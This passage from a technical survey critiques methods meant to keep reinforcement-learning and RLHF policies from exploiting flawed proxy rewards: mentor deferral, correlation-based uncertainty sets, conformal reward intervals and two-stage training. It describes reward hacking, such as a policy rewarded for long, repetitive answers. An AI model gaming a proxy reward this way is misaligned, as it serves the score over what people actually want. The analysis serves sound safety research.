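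### Deferring to a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter studied what a cautious agent could achieve with unlimited computing power. Their agent starts with a list of world models, each with a prior probability. Each model predicts the agent's observations and rewards. At every step, the agent updates the probabilities and selects models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a threshold $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case reward over the selected models.

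An agent this cautious might never explore, so it can defer to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy that the designers trust. It tends to defer when the mentor seems likely to earn more reward than the agent would in its own worst case. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. They also proved that, with $\beta$ close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause certain kinds of unprecedented event on its own. The designers don't have to list these events in advance.

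The theorems assume that the true environment is on the list, and the result about new events also needs the list to contain pessimistic copies of the true model. A copy makes the same predictions as the true model until a particular event happens, then predicts no further reward. Until the event happens, the data fit both models equally well, so their relative probability stays the same. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep the copy in the set, then in the worst case, causing the event ends all reward.

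A standard probability bound shows how high $\beta$ must be. If the true model has prior probability $p$, then with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ its updated probability never falls below $\varepsilon p$. The true model then stays in the set if $\beta$ exceeds $1-\varepsilon p$. With $p=0.001$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, $\beta$ must exceed 0.99995. If the copy started with a fiftieth of the true model's probability, keeping both requires $\beta$ above 0.999999. A model detailed enough to describe the real world would start with a far smaller probability, so the set would have to include almost every model that the agent couldn't rule out.

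The list can also contain a copy in which all reward stops after someone cures a disease for the first time. The agent can't tell beneficial new events from harmful ones, so it depends on the mentor to cause a new kind of event first. The performance result compares observed rewards, so if those are a flawed proxy, matching the mentor's score doesn't guarantee matching the mentor's true reward.

### Choosing a correlation

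Practical methods reduce the choice of uncertainty set to one or two numbers. Liu and colleagues had to choose $\rho$, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and they acknowledge that neither their method nor ORPO has a principled way of choosing it. They trained policies at nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 in four of their environments. The table shows the average true reward at three of these values, in each environment's own units.

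| | Reference policy | $\rho=0.3$ | $\rho=0.7$ | $\rho=0.9$ | Values of $\rho$ that beat the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −750 | −1,399 | −1,337 | 0.3, 0.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −19.27 | −11.01 | −11.05 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −118.3 | −51.7 | −48.2 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 7.68 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

Only 13 of the 36 settings beat the reference policy. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate correlation, around 0.3 or 0.4, when the right value is unknown. They base this on Traffic and Tomato, but in Pandemic and Glucose, training with the same values gave much worse results than no training.

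They describe their choice as a search for the correlation $\rho$ with the best worst-case score. The search doesn't need true rewards, but it can't find the true correlation either. A policy's worst-case score rises with $\rho$ whenever its average proxy reward is above the reference policy's. If training found the best policy at every correlation, the largest correlation searched would score at least as high as any other, whatever the true correlation was. The reference policy scores exactly 0 on this measure, but all 36 settings led to negative scores, so training never found the best policy. The search therefore selected the correlation at which training went least badly.

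In Tomato, the best score was at 0.2, but Liu and colleagues used 0.4, where the true reward was highest. They may have chosen 0.4 for another reason, since the policy trained at that value also spent the least time on actions the reference policy never takes. Their stated rule would still have worked in Tomato, with a true reward of 7.79.

A better method, which they describe but did not test, is to obtain true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and measure their correlation with the proxy rewards. If the measured correlation is 0.6, the usual 95% confidence interval is 0.46 to 0.71 with 100 independent labels and 0.56 to 0.64 with 1,000. A cautious designer would use the lower end. For the policy whose guaranteed gain was 0.5 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.6, using 0.46 instead reduces the guarantee to 0.24.

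This method needs access to the true reward, but only for ordinary behaviour. If the uncertainty set contains the true reward before training, it still does afterwards, because the correlation is defined under the reference policy and does not depend on the new one. However, rare errors can make the estimated correlation far too high. Suppose the proxy is exactly right except for one action in a million, which it overrates by 10,000 standard deviations. The true correlation is about 0.1, but a sample of 1,000 actions would miss the error 99.9% of the time and give a correlation of 1. Such errors, like the heavy-tailed ones that make a KL penalty fail, are very hard to detect from ordinary behaviour.

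Liu and colleagues also propose, as future work, using minimax regret to avoid choosing a correlation. The designer would compare each policy's worst-case score with the best achievable score under every possible correlation, then pick the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

### Calibrating on ordinary responses

Wang and colleagues suggest basing the starting budget on the absolute differences between proxy and gold scores, summed over a sample of the initial policy's responses to each prompt. They recommend tuning the remaining settings, such as the temperature and the budget's growth rate, by the gold score on held-out prompts. Their method therefore needs a good substitute for the true reward throughout tuning.

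The sum of differences depends on each model's zero point. If the gold model scores all 16 responses to a prompt 5 points higher than the proxy does, the differences add up to 80, twice the fixed budget used in the experiments, even though the two models rank the responses identically. A designer could avoid this by subtracting the average difference for each prompt.

Correcting for the choice of responses is harder. If the average error is 0.5 on the initial policy's responses but 5 on the responses that training leads to, the initial budget is ten times too small. The budget grows with KL divergence to allow for this, but the initial sample doesn't show how fast it should grow. Hansen and Sargent's detection-error probabilities have a similar limitation, since they can't reveal errors on responses that nobody has judged.

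*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each response its own interval using *conformal prediction*. This method measures how far predictions miss on held-out data and widens or narrows new intervals accordingly. The reward model predicts a range of quantiles for a response's rating, and the policy trains on the median. Suppose the predicted quartiles are 3, 4 and 4.5, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 8, which makes four bands. The narrowest band runs from 4 to 4.5, the narrowest pair of adjacent bands from 3 to 4.5, and the narrowest three adjacent bands from 1 to 4.5. If the actual rating is 2, covering it takes three bands.

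They count the bands needed for each response in a held-out set with known ratings. For 90% coverage with 99 held-out responses, they take the 90th smallest count. If this is three, each new response gets the narrowest run of three of its own bands. This works because, if a new response comes from the same population as the 99 others, its count is equally likely to have any rank among the hundred, so it is no larger than the 90th smallest at least 90% of the time.

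The interval can cover what people want only if the held-out ratings are close to the true reward. The theorem also requires the new response and the held-out ones to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Pan and colleagues themselves say that a policy inevitably moves outside the reward model's training distribution, and the guarantee no longer applies once it does.

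Coverage can disappear quickly even when probability ratios are capped. Suppose the held-out responses come from the reference policy, and their intervals miss 10% of the time. Best-of-10 sampling can make a response up to ten times as likely, so the intervals could miss every time. To guarantee 90% coverage for best-of-100, the designer would need intervals that miss only 0.1% of the time on the reference policy's responses, which takes at least 999 held-out ratings. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and three colleagues showed that weighting the held-out cases by the probability ratio can restore coverage. But this works only if some held-out cases resemble the new responses.

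Pan and colleagues use the widths of the intervals to reduce the influence of uncertain scores on GRPO, rather than using the intervals to define a worst case. In one example, a user asks for a brief tip, and the reward model gives 8 to a good answer and 20 to a long, repetitive one. The group's average is 9, so ordinary GRPO strongly reinforces the bad answer and slightly discourages the good one. A wide interval around the 20 would weaken this effect. In experiments on three preference datasets, Pan and colleagues report less reward hacking than with ordinary GRPO. But the quantiles for unfamiliar responses are extrapolations too, and the interval can be narrow around a wrong score, just as all the members of an ensemble can share an error.

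### Actions that the reference policy never takes

Correlation, mean and variance under the reference policy do not limit the reward of actions the policy never takes. The worst-case reward for such an action is minus infinity, so Liu and colleagues' guarantee covers only policies that never take such actions.

In theory, the penalty keeps the policy away from actions the reference policy never takes, because the ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference policy's is infinite for those actions. In practice, a neural network estimates the ratio from samples. Suppose the new policy takes an action 1% of the time, and the action never appears in 1,000 samples from the reference policy. The reference policy might take it 0.3% of the time or never, so the true ratio could be about 3 or infinite, and there are too few samples to tell which. Liu and colleagues' bound on the network's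 error assumes that the true ratio lies between two fixed positive numbers, so it doesn't cover actions that only the new policy takes.

Liu and colleagues found that ORPO with its original, briefly trained network spent 0.038% of its time in Traffic on actions outside the reference policy's behaviour. Training the network for longer reduced this to 0.018%, and the max-min policy spent no measurable time on such actions. The network detected none in Pandemic and Glucose, but they warn that it may have missed some.

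Their worst-case scores leave these actions out. For Tomato, they also show how to add them back by assuming a lowest possible reward $R_{\min}$, again in standard deviations:

| | Worst-case score |
|---|---|
| ORPO, better-trained network | $-1.09+0.0000309\,R_{\min}$ |
| Max-min | $-1.37+0.0000101\,R_{\min}$ |

They consider the max-min policy more robust because it spends less time on unseen actions. But by these formulas, its worst case is better only if $R_{\min}$ is below about −13,500 standard deviations. A known floor on the reward would make the worst case finite, but the floor is another assumption about the true reward, and the comparison between policies can depend on it.

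Language models give every possible response some probability, and a designer can calculate the ratio for a single response exactly. But the designer may still lack evidence about that response's reward. If the reference policy gives a response once in $10^{50}$ attempts, nobody will have rated it, and a limit on the proxy's average error under the reference policy allows an enormous error on that response.

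### Training again after a cautious start

Developers often train a policy on a fixed set of comparisons and then continue training it against a reward model. The policy from the first stage becomes the reference policy for the second, so an uncertainty set calibrated on the earlier policy may no longer fit. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution in the first stage can even make exploitation worse in the second.

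They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by direct preference optimisation, with penalties of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38 for moving away from the original model. They then trained each version against a proxy, the average of three smaller reward models, while measuring its accuracy on school mathematics problems. They divided the proxy and the accuracy by their starting values, and measured damage as the total amount by which the rescaled proxy exceeded the rescaled accuracy during training. The damage rose with the penalty, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

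Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation across three settings, with a p-value below 0.05. But three results can come in only six orders, so a perfectly rising order has a one-in-six probability by chance, and no test based on that order can reach significance at the 5% level. Sahoo and colleagues do acknowledge that three settings are too few to establish the power law they fit to the results.

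The measure of damage is also doubtful. The gap between proxy and accuracy was negative for most of training and reached −3 million at the lowest penalty, perhaps because a starting value was close to zero. The total ignores all the negative values. The second-stage penalty also increased with the first-stage penalty, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Their explanation is that a strong penalty makes responses less varied, which leaves the optimiser fewer ways to improve except by exploiting the reward models. But entropy, the measure of variety, was almost the same in all three versions (0.81 to 0.82). In their appendix, they also set out to prove that entropy falls as the penalty rises, but derive the opposite. Disagreement between the reward models did increase, from 1.80 to 2.09, which fits the claim that the more cautious policies were easier to exploit.

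The idea is still plausible because a narrow policy gives later training fewer good alternatives to reinforce. A fair test would use the same second-stage penalty in every run, try more than three first-stage penalties, and repeat each run with several random seeds.
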